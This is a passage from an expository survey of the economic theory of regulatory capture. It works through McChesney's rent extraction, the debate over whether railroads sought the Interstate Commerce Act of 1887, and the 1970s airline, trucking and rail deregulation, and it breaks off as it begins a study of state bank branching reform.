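Peltzman and Becker both treat politicians as brokers who respond to what groups want. *Rent Extraction and Rent Creation in the Economic Theory of Regulation*, a 1987 paper by the legal scholar Fred McChesney, gives politicians a more active role. People organize to avoid losses from government as well as to obtain gains, so a politician can also raise money by threatening an industry with a harmful law and then dropping it in return for payment. McChesney calls this rent extraction, as opposed to the rent creation that Stigler described.

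Suppose a company has built a plant that it cannot move or sell, and a proposed price cap would cost it $8 million. If the bill has a one-in-four chance of passing, its expected cost is $2 million, and the company would pay up to that amount to have the bill withdrawn. The politician does not have to want the law, as long as the threat is credible. Industries with large fixed investments make the best targets because they cannot leave. Even if the company pays, another politician could make the same threat next year. If investors expect this, they will build fewer plants, so the threat can do economic damage even if the law never passes.

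One of McChesney's examples is used-car sales. In 1975 Congress told the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, to write rules for used-car dealers. The commission's eventual rule would have made dealers disclose known defects. The dealers lobbied and contributed to campaigns, and in 1982 Congress vetoed the rule. McChesney reads this as a threat that legislators created and then took payment to remove. The events would also fit corrosive capture, in which an industry defeats a rule that protects the public. Choosing between these readings would require knowing whether the legislators ever wanted the rule to take effect.

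Data on campaign money have the same ambiguity. McChesney (2002) calculated that political action committees, which collect donations from company employees, union members and others and pass them to candidates, paid out an average of $411,109 for each seat in Congress in 1997–98. About 82 percent of the money given to candidates went to sitting members, and he estimated that each received at least $338,126. Groups paying for favours and groups paying to be left alone would both give mainly to people in office. Payments to be left alone would not show up in voting records either, since a bill that its sponsor has dropped never comes to a vote.

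The distinction between rent extraction and rent creation matters for diagnosing capture. An industry that pays to avoid a pointless or harmful rule has not turned regulation away from the public interest, and may be more like a victim of extortion. Heavy lobbying therefore does not by itself show that an industry controls its regulator. McChesney did not think that extraction explained everything. The same politician may sell a licence to one industry and take money from another in return for not regulating it. The subtitle of *A New Economic Theory of Regulation*, a 1999 review by Douglas Ginsburg, sets rent extraction against rent creation, but an Independent Institute review of McChesney's book *Money for Nothing* stresses that he meant his model to supplement the older ones.

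### Whether any outcome could refute the theory

Peltzman's model can accommodate almost any single price. In the example, a price of *p* implies a weight on profit of

*w = (100 − p) / (120 − 2p)*

A price of $30 implies a weight of about 1.17, and a price of $50 implies a weight of 2.5. Even the competitive price fits, with a weight of 1. An economist who infers the weight from the price alone has described the result in political language without explaining it. Posner had made much the same complaint about Stigler's theory.

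The theory can be tested when something other than the weight changes, such as costs or demand. If the groups' political position stays the same, the model predicts which way the price should move. The prediction about slumps also requires an assumption about how the weight responds to falling profits. A more demanding test would be to measure each group's political strength beforehand, from its size, wealth and organization, and use that to predict the policy.

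The approach has survived mainly in a looser form. In his essay in Lancieri and colleagues, Peltzman says that the strong version of capture soon gave way to competition and negotiation among many interests, and that economists later turned from general theories to particular cases. He still thinks the industry will always be heard, and that any other interest has to organize and deliver political pressure to be heard. This description of regulatory politics is plausible but much harder to refute than a predicted price. Peltzman, as quoted by Conversable Economist, also describes "reverse capture", in which regulation creates an industry, as with biofuels. The models do not explain this well because they start with groups that already exist.

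### Do legislators vote for interests or for beliefs?

Legislative votes allow a more direct test. If politicians simply trade favours for support, their constituents' economic interests should predict how they vote, and the politicians' own beliefs should add little to the prediction.

Joseph Kalt and Mark Zupan tested this in *Capture and Ideology in the Economic Theory of Politics* (1984), using US Senate votes on coal strip mining. They measured the economic interests in each state, including those of surface mines, competing underground mines and coal users. They measured ideology using an environmental group's ratings of each senator's votes on other subjects. Because these ratings could partly reflect what a senator's state wanted, Kalt and Zupan also removed the part that the state's characteristics could explain. The remaining part still helped considerably to predict the votes.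 Economic interests mattered too, but senators did not seem to act only on behalf of those interests.

Peltzman (1984), in *Constituent Interest and Congressional Voting*, argued that studies of this kind measured the wrong constituents, because a senator needs to please only enough supporters to win, not the average resident of the state. For example, if a state is divided equally between miners and farmers and each group elects one senator, the two senators may vote differently because each serves the people who elected them. But the state's average characteristics are the same for both senators, so the difference looks like ideology. Peltzman therefore gave more weight to the economic characteristics of each senator's own supporters. This made constituents' interests better predictors, but how much they explained varied with the type of vote.

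Later evidence has mostly gone against a purely economic explanation. Coates reports in *Legislative voting and the economic theory of politics* that, in the empirical literature, a legislator's ideology explains more of the variation in votes than measures of constituents' interests do. Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal reached a similar conclusion about the votes that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Matsusaka (2024) also finds that ideology is the main explanation, with constituents' opinions second. If legislators followed public opinion mainly to keep their seats, they should follow it more closely when elections are competitive or the media are watching, but Matsusaka found no reliable sign of this. The evidence fits better with voters choosing candidates who already share their views.

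This is a problem for Peltzman's model, which relies on politicians adjusting policy to gain support, though more for its account of legislation than for its account of what agencies do afterwards. Legislators vote in public, often on questions that divide the parties, whereas few voters have any opinion about a freight rate or a taxi licence. An interest group can also influence policy without changing anyone's mind, by funding candidates who already agree with it. If they won, their votes would look ideological even though the group's money had helped elect them.

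## Did the railroads want the Interstate Commerce Commission?

The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first major federal regulatory agency in the United States. Peltzman thinks industries usually resist new regulation, but the historian Gabriel Kolko argued that the railroads wanted this law from the start. Economists and historians have disagreed about it ever since, partly because "the railroads captured the Commission" can mean that they started the campaign for the law, shaped its terms, profited from it or later came to control the agency. Each claim needs its own evidence because some could be true while others are false.

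### Monopoly on short routes, price wars on long ones

In the 1880s, a farmer shipping grain from a small town usually had access to only one railroad, which charged him close to a monopoly price. Between Chicago and the Atlantic ports, several railroads competed with one another and with ships on the Great Lakes. A farmer partway along the line could therefore pay more than a Chicago merchant whose grain travelled further over the same track. In *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887*, Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast (1987) call the farmer's route a short-haul market and the merchant's a long-haul market.

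The railroads tried to limit competition on the long routes by forming cartels, in which competitors agree to keep prices up. The best known was the Joint Executive Committee. *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2013) describes how the committee set official rates for eastbound freight from Chicago and allotted each railroad a share of the traffic. Such agreements were legal at the time, but the courts would not enforce them, so a railroad could secretly undercut the official rate and take its rivals' customers. Between 1880 and 1886 the official rate for grain ranged from 12.5 to 40 cents per 100 pounds.

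A low rate does not prove that the cartel had broken down. Rates could also fall because the harvest was poor or because the ice on the lakes had melted and ships were running again. To separate these causes, Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used weekly data and a model in which the price depends on costs, demand and how strongly the railroads compete:

*price = marginal cost / (1 − θ/e)*

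Marginal cost is the cost of carrying a little more freight. The elasticity *e* is the percentage by which traffic falls when the price rises by 1 percent. The number *θ* runs from 0, when competition drives the price down to marginal cost, to 1, when the railroads act together as a monopolist. For example, if carrying another 100 pounds cost 12 cents and *e* were 2, the price would be 12 cents under full competition and 24 cents under a perfect cartel.

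Porter tested and rejected the hypothesis that costs and demand alone explained the changes in price and traffic. He concluded that the railroads had switched between cooperation and price wars. He estimated that the cartel held in 246 of the 328 weeks, including every week of 1880 and 1883 but only half of 1881 and half of 1885.

In later studies, Mariuzzo and Walsh traced the cartel's breakdowns to unexpected changes in New York grain prices, and Ellison (1994) found some support for a theory that Porter had developed with Edward Green. In this theory, a railroad that sees prices fall cannot tell whether demand has dropped or a rival has cheated, so the members respond to unexpectedly low prices with a temporary price war, which makes cheating less attractive. *The JEC Revisited* adds that heavy debts may have made the railroads less reliable partners, since a cartel of express companies,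 all of them creditors, had no breakdowns in the same period. If the cartel's main weakness was that members could cut rates secretly, a law requiring every railroad to publish its rates could have helped it.

### What the Act required

The Act followed almost twenty years of debate and more than 150 bills, according to vLex's *Interstate Commerce Act 24 Stat. 379 (1887)*. It had four main requirements for railroads that carried traffic between states:

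- Rates had to be "reasonable and just", without special discounts for favoured customers or undue preference for particular towns.
- Each railroad had to publish its rates and keep to them.
- Competing railroads could not pool their traffic or revenue, which means dividing it among themselves by agreement.
- A railroad could not charge more for a shorter haul than for a longer one that included it, over the same line and in the same direction, if the circumstances were substantially similar. This was the short-haul clause.

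A five-member commission would help enforce these rules. It could set aside an unreasonable rate but could not replace it. In special cases it could also exempt a railroad from the short-haul clause, according to the text in the Surface Transportation Board's *Interstate Commerce Act of 1887*.

The Act as a whole does not clearly favor either side. The ban on pooling took away the railroads' main method of controlling competition, and the short-haul clause restricted their most profitable prices. But published rates made it easier to catch a railroad that undercut the others. The National Archives' *Milestone Documents* says that both major parties and pressure groups from every region supported the Act, and that its terms often contradicted one another.

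### Kolko's case and its critics

For decades, most historians thought that farmers and other shippers had demanded protection from the railroads, which fought regulation bitterly. Kolko challenged this account in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965). According to Harbeson's (1967) review, *Railroads and Regulation, 1877–1916*, Kolko argued that the railroads did more than farmers or other shippers to promote federal regulation between 1877 and 1916. In Kolko's view, the railroads could not keep rates and profits stable by themselves and hoped the federal government would do it. They also expected federal regulators to be easier to influence than the states, whose rules they considered punitive.

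The economist Paul MacAvoy, also writing in 1965, argued that the Commission had helped sustain the long-haul cartels. The evidence most often cited for this view, which later writers called revisionist, is that long-haul rates rose and became steadier after 1887.

Some railroad men asked for federal help. *The Progressive Era*, by the libertarian economist Murray Rothbard, describes an 1877 article in which John A. Wright, a director of the Pennsylvania Railroad, called for the government to fix rates and prosecute those who broke them. Rothbard admired Kolko's work because it suggested that big business needed the state to protect it from competition.

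Kolko's claim was more limited than some of his admirers implied. He conceded that the railroads had not deliberately started the movement for regulation and that no bill could have passed without shippers' support. But he thought shippers were so divided that the railroads could always find some group of shippers to speak for them. This argument is hard to test, because if shippers who agreed with the railroads are counted as acting for the railroads, even a campaign led by shippers can look like a railroad campaign.

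Robert Bradley and Roger Donway, who are sympathetic to free markets themselves, compared Kolko's quotations with the original documents. Their 2015 article on Econlib, an economics website, makes three main charges:

- Albert Fink, who ran the railroads' pools, told a House committee in 1882 that if voluntary efforts failed and the government had to act, it should begin by making pools legal. Kolko cut the words that made this conditional, so Fink seemed to be asking for a law at once. On the next page of his testimony, Fink said it would be better for the government not to interfere yet, "and perhaps not at any time."
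- Kolko suggested that an attorney for the Philadelphia and Reading Railroad had written an early federal bill in 1876. The claim goes back to an anonymous newspaper column from 1880, which also said that the railroad's president, Franklin Gowen, supported the principles of a later bill. Other newspapers reported that Gowen had attacked that bill and doubted whether Congress had the power to regulate railroads at all.
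- Charles Francis Adams, president of the Union Pacific, told senators in 1885 that he wanted a commission that could only investigate and publish its findings. He accepted a somewhat stronger one after the senators made clear that this would not be enough.

The first two charges are serious and weaken Kolko's claim that the railroads led the campaign. The third can be read in more than one way. Adams may have been trying to limit the damage from a law he did not want, but he would still have been trying to shape it. His testimony does not support the idea that he wanted regulation for its own sake.

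In an earlier essay, *Reconsidering Gabriel Kolko*, Bradley and Donway (2013) also question what Kolko inferred from the railroads' willingness to accept some regulation. States had created many railroads by special charter, often with public duties attached, so railroad executives could not easily claim that their companies were purely private. Their acceptance of some regulation is therefore little evidence that they wanted more.

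Harbeson's objections concern the results of regulation as well as its origins. The Elkins Act of 1903, which strengthened the ban on secret discounts, increased railroad earnings, and Harbeson grants that a few large firms can keep prices up more easily without such discounts. But he argues that nobody has shown that the Act caused a significant rise in published rates or led to unreasonable earnings. Railroads may have earned more just by collecting the prices they already advertised.

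### How a rule for small shippers could raise railroad profits

Interests varied among shippers and among railroads. A small-town farmer wanted lower short-haul rates, while a Chicago merchant already had competing railroads to choose from. Railroads with many captive customers also had different interests from those that depended on competitive traffic. Gilligan and colleagues therefore propose a multiple-interest account, in which the Interstate Commerce Act could benefit some shippers and some railroads at once.

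Their model concerns the short-haul clause. Several railroads compete in one long-haul market, and each also has a monopoly in its own short-haul market. Without regulation, the short-haul price is higher. The clause requires the two prices to be equal, and a railroad can comply by lowering its short-haul price, raising its long-haul price, or both.

Suppose two railroads compete for long-haul freight, each has a monopoly in its own short-haul market, and carrying an extra carload costs nothing. Long-haul shippers want *60 − p* carloads at price *p*, and shippers in each short-haul market want *(60 − p)/2*. Each railroad decides how much long-haul freight to carry, taking the other's amount as given. Without the clause, each carries 20 carloads of long-haul freight at $20 and earns $400. Each also charges the monopoly price of $30 in its short-haul market, where it carries 15 carloads and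 earns $450. Its total revenue, which here is also its profit, is $850.

Under the clause, a railroad that carries more long-haul freight pushes down the long-haul price and must then cut its short-haul price as well. Extra long-haul freight has become less attractive, so each railroad carries less of it. Suppose the other railroad carries 18 carloads. The long-haul market will then take *42 − p* carloads from the first railroad, whose profit is

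*p(42 − p) + p(60 − p)/2 = 72p − 1.5p²*

This is greatest at a price of $24, at which the railroad carries 18 carloads of long-haul freight, the same as its competitor. Neither can gain by changing its choice, so this is the new equilibrium:

| | Without the clause | With the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Long-haul price | $20 | $24 |
| Short-haul price | $30 | $24 |
| Each railroad's long-haul profit | $400 | $432 |
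| Each railroad's short-haul profit | $450 | $432 |
| Each railroad's total profit | $850 | $864 |

The railroads have made no agreement, but the long-haul price has moved towards the $30 that a cartel would choose. Each railroad gains $32 on long hauls and loses $18 on short ones. Short-haul shippers also gain, at the expense of long-haul shippers.

The long-haul price rises only if each railroad thinks its own traffic affects that price. If the railroads compete perfectly on price, each undercuts the others until the price just covers costs. A single railroad then cannot raise the long-haul price by carrying less, so it can comply only by cutting its short-haul price, and it loses money.

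Profits can also fall when competition is weaker. Suppose short-haul shippers will pay more, so that they want *(90 − p)/2* carloads and the monopoly price is $45. The clause then brings both prices to $30, and each railroad gains $50 on long hauls but loses $112.50 on short ones. Gilligan and colleagues therefore treat the effect on profits as an empirical question. Their model shows that a rule can help small shippers and raise railroad profits at the same time, but it doesn't show that the clause did so.

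### What share and wheat prices suggest

If investors expect a new law to raise a company's profits, the company's share price should rise as soon as they learn about the law. An event study compares a share's return when news arrives with the return predicted from general market conditions, and attributes the difference to the news.

Gilligan and colleagues applied this method to monthly share prices from 1884 to 1888. They chose two events. In October 1886 the Supreme Court ruled in the *Wabash* case that states could not regulate railroad traffic between states, and Congress agreed on a compromise bill within six weeks. In April and May 1887 the new Commission began work and held its first hearings on the short-haul clause. Coal companies served as examples of short-haul shippers. The estimated increases in share value were as follows:

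| Companies | *Wabash* decision | Commission's first months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal mining | 9.1% | 6.7% | 15.8% |
| Joint Executive Committee railroads | 3.3% | 7.7% | 11.0% |
| Southern railroads | 10.0% | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| Western railroads | 1.2% | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| Mainly short-haul railroads | 1.5% | 2.6% | 4.1% |
| Iowa Pool railroads | 0.2% | 2.1% | 2.3% |

Only the totals for coal companies, Joint Executive Committee railroads and southern railroads differed statistically from zero. Still, a group of shippers and some railroads both seem to have gained, as the multiple-interest account predicts.

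The researchers also compared the railroad groups. Railroads with unstable cartels did not gain the most, although they should have if the Act helped mainly by stabilizing weak cartels. The gains were larger where railroads earned a high return on their capital, which the researchers took as a sign of monopoly on short routes. This favours their explanation over MacAvoy's, but the comparison involves only five groups of railroads, and return on capital is an indirect measure of monopoly.

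The results also changed before publication. In the 1987 working paper, every railroad group's share prices rose during the Commission's first months. The 1990 version, published in the RAND Journal of Economics under the same title, *The economic incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887*, still reports that share prices responded to the Act's approach as the model predicted, but it finds that the Commission's early rulings reduced some of the railroads' gains. The model would predict larger gains, because the Commission interpreted the short-haul clause strictly. The researchers acknowledged that this result was inconsistent with the clause being an important mechanism of early regulation. They still supported the multiple-interest account, but the later result weakens their explanation of how the railroads gained.

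Another problem is that the *Wabash* decision made a federal law more likely but also freed railroads from state regulation they disliked. Their shares could have risen because state regulation ended, even if investors expected the federal law to be harmful.

Prager (1989), in *Using Stock Price Data to Measure the Effects of Regulation*, tracked railroad share prices over a longer period. She found that the Act raised them significantly and that they fell in the 1890s when court decisions severely restricted the Commission's powers. If regulation had mainly hurt the railroads, prices should have risen after those decisions. Prager concludes that the railroads wanted regulation to help enforce their cartels. However, the multiple-interest model can explain the same pattern without a cartel, since railroads that had gained from the short-haul clause would lose when the courts weakened it.

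These tests all require the researcher to know when investors changed their expectations. Binder (1985), in *Measuring the Effects of Regulation with Stock Price Data*, examined twenty major changes in regulation since 1887 and found that event studies had surprisingly little ability to detect their effects, because investors had usually anticipated the official announcements. A study that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence that there was none. A positive finding is stronger evidence, but it still depends on the researcher having chosen the right months, and the right months for 1886 are disputed. Gilligan and colleagues think the *Wabash* decision broke a deadlock between the House and Senate. Kolko thought both chambers were already determined to pass a law, and if investors agreed, the decision gave them much less reason to change their expectations about federal regulation.

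Wheat prices provide evidence from the shippers' side, because the difference in price between two cities reflects the cost of moving wheat between them. *The Effects of the Interstate Commerce Act on Transport Costs* (Blonigen and Cristea 2013) compares these differences across American cities before and after the Act, using European cities as a control group. It finds no effect on the level of American transport costs but a substantial fall in their volatility, and concludes that the Act helped stabilize cartel prices after a period of price wars.

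Kolko thought the railroads wanted steadier rates. Ending price wars should also raise the average rate, unless something else reduces it, but Blonigen and Cristea found no such increase. Rates might have become steadier because railroads were required to publish them, even without a successful cartel. Shippers may also have welcomed predictable rates, so the fall in volatility does not show that the railroads gained at their expense.

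### How the House voted

The main dispute in Congress was between a bill from John Reagan of Texas, who had promoted regulation in the House for over a decade, and one sponsored by Shelby Cullom, which was easier on the railroads and which the Senate preferred. On 30 July 1886 the House chose Reagan's bill by 134 votes to 104. Members from the former Confederate states supported it by 57 to 4, and without them it would have lost. *The Enduring Nineteenth-Century Battle for Economic Regulation* (Poole and Rosenthal 1993) points out that most earlier research had overlooked the South and concentrated on the lines between Chicago and New York.

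In *Regulation and the theory of legislative choice* (1989), Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast explained the votes on the Interstate Commerce Act by the economic interests of each district. Their measures included the value of farmland, the amount of railroad capital and the return that railroads earned. Poole and Rosenthal later compared these measures with each member's long-term political position, estimated from all his votes over his career. The main dimension ran from southern Democrats, who were generally hostile to large corporations, to northeastern Republicans, who were friendlier to them.

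Political position predicted the votes better. On the choice between Reagan's bill and Cullom's, it correctly classified 92 percent of members, compared with 81 percent for the economic measures. Guessing that every member voted with the majority would have been right 56 percent of the time. Combining the two sets of measures raised the figure to 96 percent, so the economic measures added some predictive power. On the final compromise in January 1887, which passed by 230 to 48 on Poole and Rosenthal's count, neither set did much better than guessing.

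The alignment took time to develop. In three votes on railroad regulation in 1878, members' political positions predicted how they voted only moderately better than guessing. By December 1884, they usually predicted the votes of about 90 percent of members correctly. But those later votes included amendments on racial discrimination and "separate but equal" treatment, so some of the division between North and South may have had little to do with freight rates.

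Poole and Rosenthal acknowledge that their comparison is uneven, because they could estimate a typical member's political position precisely from about nine hundred votes, while their economic measures described whole states rather than districts. A member's general outlook could also reflect economic interests. Northern investors had gained control of many southern railroads, so southerners could support regulation to move income from North to South. Members might also have traded support on railroads for support on other issues. The votes therefore do not rule out economic motives, but they fit a broad regional and party conflict better than a contest over particular railroad routes.

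### Did the railroads capture the Commission?

The railroads probably did not start the movement for federal regulation. Kolko conceded this, and Bradley and Donway trace the campaign to independent oil producers, who had a Pennsylvania congressman introduce the 1876 bill against rebates and unequal rates. Wright's article shows that at least one railroad director wanted federal control, but not that the industry did. Reagan's southern supporters were also unlikely to be acting for the railroads, because they consistently backed the tougher bill.

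The railroads had more success in shaping the law. In the 1989 account by Gilligan and his co-authors, as Poole and Rosenthal summarize it, railroads opposed both the pooling ban and the short-haul clause, and preferred a commission to fixed rules enforced by the courts. They got a commission that could grant exceptions to the short-haul clause. But the Act still included the clause, and it banned pools, which Fink had wanted Congress to legalize. *Regulation and the theory of legislative choice* attributes the mixed result to the need for a majority in both chambers, since different interests were strong in each. The Act looks like a compromise that the railroads influenced considerably but did not dictate.

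The evidence that some railroads profited is stronger. Gilligan et al. and Prager both found that railroad shares rose with the Act, and the later fall in Prager's study is difficult to explain if the Commission mainly harmed the industry. How the railroads profited is less clear. The steadier wheat costs fit the cartel explanation, while the gains to coal companies fit the multiple-interest account. Neither finding shows intent. If railroads made money from the short-haul clause after opposing it, that does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture.

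The railroads do not seem to have controlled the early Commission. In June 1887, in a case involving the Louisville and Nashville Railroad, the Commission ruled that it would allow few exceptions to the short-haul clause. Harbeson cites the judge Henry Friendly, who considered that opinion a model for administrators. The Commission had issued some temporary exemptions in its first months but continued none of them. Ten years later it claimed to have ended flagrant violations everywhere except in parts of the Southeast.

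The courts did much more than the Commission to weaken the clause. In 1897 the Supreme Court ruled in the *Alabama Midland* case that competition from ships could make circumstances different enough for the clause not to apply. This removed much of the clause's force, since railroads often charged less for long hauls because they faced competition there. Congress did not restore effective control until 1910. The complaints Stigler discussed concerned a much later Commission, which also regulated trucking. Even if that Commission favoured the railroads, its conduct would be poor evidence of why Congress created the agency in 1887.

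## Airline, trucking and bank deregulation as a test of capture theory

In 1971 Stigler used the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) and the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) as examples of agencies that served the industries they regulated. Within ten years Congress had voted to close the CAB and had taken away much of the ICC's power. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 phased out federal control of fares and routes. In 1980 the Motor Carrier Act opened trucking to new firms, and the Staggers Rail Act freed most railroad rates from regulation.

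Most airlines and their employees' unions opposed reform at first. Trucking companies and the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, lobbied hard against the 1980 act. Capture theory explains why regulation benefited these groups, but it doesn't explain why they failed to keep it.

### What the two agencies protected

The Civil Aeronautics Board protected airlines from newcomers and from one another. Airlines already flying in 1938 kept their routes, and a large airline that wanted to enter a route another airline served had to show that it would not harm that airline's business. Borenstein and Rose (2014), in *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?*, report that on 23 of the 100 largest routes in 1958, one airline had at least 90 percent of the traffic, and on another 57, two airlines together had that much.

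The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) had no power over flights within a single state, so fares within California and Texas could be compared with regulated fares. In *Air Transportation Deregulation*, Bailey, who was a CAB commissioner during the reform, gives the fares that a Senate inquiry used. In 1974 Pacific Southwest Airlines charged $18.75 for the 338 miles between San Francisco and Los Angeles, or 5.5 cents a mile. Regulated airlines charged $41.67 for the 399 miles between Boston and Washington, or 10.4 cents a mile. The two routes had similar traffic, and bad weather did not explain the gap. On most routes the regulated fare was $20 to $30 higher, and the airlines' own trade association could account for only about $6 of the difference.

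Much of the difference came from how the airlines used their planes. Pacific Southwest fitted 158 seats into a Boeing 727-200 and filled 60 percent of them, while American Airlines fitted 121 and filled 55 percent. Pacific Southwest therefore carried about 95 passengers a flight, and American about 67. If both flights cost the same to operate, Pacific Southwest spent 30 percent less on each passenger. Southwest Airlines also made money on low fares in Texas from the early 1970s. Bailey estimates that fares in lightly regulated states were about half the regulated level.

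In trucking, the ICC limited the number of licences to carry goods on particular routes, and firms could sell them to each other. From 1948 truckers could also set rates jointly without risking antitrust prosecution. Langlois (2021), in *An Elephants' Graveyard*, a history of American deregulation, reports that in the mid-1970s a licence was worth about half a million dollars at 1982 prices. The price depended on the rents buyers expected. A buyer who wanted a 10 percent return would pay $500,000 only if the licence brought in about $50,000 a year. The licences lost all their market value once newcomers could obtain them easily. The number of authorized carriers rose from 17,000 in 1980 to more than 40,000 in 1990.

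Air passengers gained from deregulation, though by less than the total fall in fares. Bailey reports that the average inflation-adjusted fare per mile fell by more than half between 1970 and 2006, but fares had already been falling under regulation. A better comparison is with the fares that the CAB's formula would have produced. Borenstein and Rose, cited by Langlois, estimate that actual fares in 2011 were 26 percent lower than those, saving passengers about $31 billion that year. The estimate assumes that the Board would have kept its formula for another three decades.

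Langlois cites an estimate that shippers and consumers gained at least $20 billion a year, in 1988 dollars, from railroad and trucking reform combined. The evidence on railroads alone is mixed. A review of the Staggers Act published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that inflation-adjusted railroad rates fell by about 40 percent in the thirty years after 1980. But *The Costs of Price Regulation* found that deregulation neither lowered general rate levels nor shifted much traffic to railroads from trucks and barges, and it put the annual cost of regulation at only about $90 million. The findings may differ because regulation did most of its damage by slowing innovation. Researchers quoted in an article on Bunk, a history website, concluded that the loss from slower productivity growth was much larger than the loss from freight travelling by the wrong kind of carrier.

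### Had the rents already disappeared?

Peltzman (1989) reassessed the theory in light of these reforms in *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation*. Langlois draws from that paper the argument that regulation can destroy the rents it creates. When rising costs have used up most of the rents, the industry has little left to defend, and the coalition that supported regulation collapses.

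Suppose 180 people a day want to fly a route at a regulated fare of $100, and each flight costs $6,000. Two flights with 90 passengers each would earn the airlines a combined profit of $6,000. The airlines are not allowed to cut fares, but each can attract passengers from its rival by adding another departure time. A third flight would reduce the load to 60 passengers per flight and eliminate the profit. Passengers would still pay $100, although a fare of $67 would have covered the cost of two flights. A high price is therefore poor evidence that an industry is earning high rents.

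Regulated airlines bought the newest jets, flew them about half full and put piano lounges in some Boeing 747s. Two Civil Aeronautics Board economists, Kaplan and Graham, wrote that the Board had deliberately set fares above cost in many markets, which encouraged airlines to provide unneeded services.

But most airlines fought to keep the system. An airline that makes only a normal profit can still lose heavily when the rules change if it has bought large jets for protected routes. Two of the four biggest airlines, Eastern and TWA, did not survive in the deregulated market. The timing is also a problem for Peltzman's explanation, because planes had been flying little more than half full for at least a decade before the reform.

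The railroads fit the explanation best. The ICC kept their return on capital low and sometimes stopped them from competing. In the early 1960s the Southern Railway introduced a grain car four times the usual size and asked to cut its grain rates by more than half. The ICC resisted, partly to protect Southern's competitors, and the railroad spent four years in litigation. In 1970 the Penn Central, the largest railroad by revenue, went bankrupt. Congress combined it with other failing lines to form Conrail, a government-owned railroad that at first lost more than $30 million a quarter. By then the railroads had few rents to protect, and taxpayers were paying for Conrail's losses.

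Peltzman's explanation fails most clearly in trucking. Langlois puts the rents at about 15 percent of total revenue, shared between the licensed firms and the Teamsters. A license could sell for half a million dollars, so it had not lost its value. The truckers were well organized and had a great deal to lose, but they still failed to prevent deregulation.

Air cargo deregulation was easier for interest-group theory to explain, because the cargo airlines wanted it. The CAB had refused to let Federal Express fly larger planes, so the company sent several small jets along the same route at the same time, which cost it about $12 million a year. The established cargo airlines joined its campaign. The passenger airlines, which also carried freight, were preoccupied with the bill on passenger fares and did not oppose them. Congress deregulated air cargo in November 1977, almost a year before passenger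 travel. The outcome fits Stigler's theory, since the winners were a few companies with large stakes and no organized opponents.

### Economists and political entrepreneurs

In *The Politics of Deregulation* (1985), the political scientists Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk argued instead that economists had largely agreed that this kind of regulation was harmful, and that politicians and officials who adopted their advice defeated well-organized industries. Noll (2016), in *The Economics and Politics of the Slowdown in Regulatory Reform*, also thinks that the reforms of the late 1970s rested largely on economic research.

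The airline reform supports this view. In 1962 the economist Richard Caves found no evidence that a large airline network was cheaper to run than a small one, which removed the main argument for controlling entry. Other economists then documented the low fares in California. In 1975 Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings designed by Stephen Breyer, a Harvard law professor, and the comparison between California and Boston became part of the public case for reform. Bailey interprets the episode as what the political scientist James Wilson called entrepreneurial politics, in which a politician takes up the cause of a large, unorganized group against a small, organized one. She helped carry out the reform, so she may overrate the reformers. But it is hard to name an organized group that could have brought it about, since passengers were poorly organized and most airlines opposed it.

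For years, the trucking industry's allies in Congress had only needed to block new bills to preserve regulation. Presidents Ford and Carter then appointed commissioners who favoured competition to the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), and these commissioners began to relax the rules themselves. To stop them, the truckers now needed Congress to pass a law, which Carter could veto, and he threatened to veto any bill that did too little to open the industry. Stigler had advised reformers to change the ICC's political support, but the two presidents changed its commissioners while the truckers' lobby was still strong.

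In 1977, President Carter made the economist Alfred Kahn chairman of the Civil Aeronautics Board. Under Kahn, the Board allowed more discount fares and moved to open routes at underused airports. It chose changes that would help passengers without immediately hurting airlines, so that Congress could see competition working before it voted on deregulation.

Ideas do not explain when deregulation happened, however. According to Altshuler, academic criticism of regulation spread from law to the other social sciences during the 1950s, when political scientists were already describing agencies as captured. Every president since Eisenhower had favoured opening up trucking. So the economists' advice was available long before Congress took it. Noll reports that reform slowed dramatically in the early 1980s, although the same kind of research was still available.

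Inflation may have given politicians a selfish reason to deregulate. Prices rose quickly in the 1970s, and wage and price controls had failed, so politicians wanted any policy that promised to lower prices. Derthick and Quirk's explanation is hard to separate from the economic one here, because economists provided the policy but politicians had their own reason to adopt it.

### Why Gerald Ford changed sides

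In his essay in Lancieri and colleagues, Peltzman recalls an early attempt at reform that failed. He joined the staff of President Nixon's Council of Economic Advisers in 1970 and served on a committee that considered more competition in railroads and trucking. The truckers and Teamsters lobbied against it. The railroads and the companies that shipped goods stood to gain but did not actively lobby for it.

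Gerald Ford, the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, then called a meeting at the White House. He told the committee that most of the 435 representatives had some truckers and a Teamsters branch in their district, and that a reform bill would force Republicans to take a dangerous vote. The administration dropped the plan.

Ford became president in 1974. The economist Paul MacAvoy later told Peltzman that Ford asked him on MacAvoy's first day at the Council to make transport deregulation its highest priority, and said he wanted a bill within 18 months. Within five years, Congress had enacted everything on the 1971 committee's agenda.

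Peltzman explains Ford's change of position as "same man, different times." By 1975 inflation had made falling prices politically valuable, and Congress was about to start paying for the failed railroads. He does not think becoming president is enough to explain Ford's change, because a president also has to worry about his party's members of Congress.

The story cannot show whether Ford's job or the economic conditions mattered more, because both changed at the same time. The record of earlier presidents suggests that the job mattered more than Peltzman allows. If presidents since Eisenhower had wanted to deregulate trucking, in good times and bad, a national electorate probably does make a politician more willing to offend a well-organized industry. But those presidents did not succeed, so the economic conditions of the 1970s may better explain why reform passed than why Ford wanted it.

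### Which states freed their banks first?

Congress deregulated each transport industry only once, which leaves few cases to compare. Banking offers many more, because each state set its own rules on bank branches. In the early 1970s most states limited where a bank could open branches, and some allowed none at all. States adopted these limits partly to raise money, since they could collect more from a bank with a local monopoly. Small banks later defended the limits because they kept out larger, more efficient competitors.

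Kroszner and Strahan, in *What Drives Deregulation?*, a 1999 study, examined the 39 states that still restricted branching in 1970. They recorded when each state first allowed a bank to buy other banks and turn them into branches, which 36 of the states had done by 1992. They then used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a state will deregulate in a given year if it has not yet done so:

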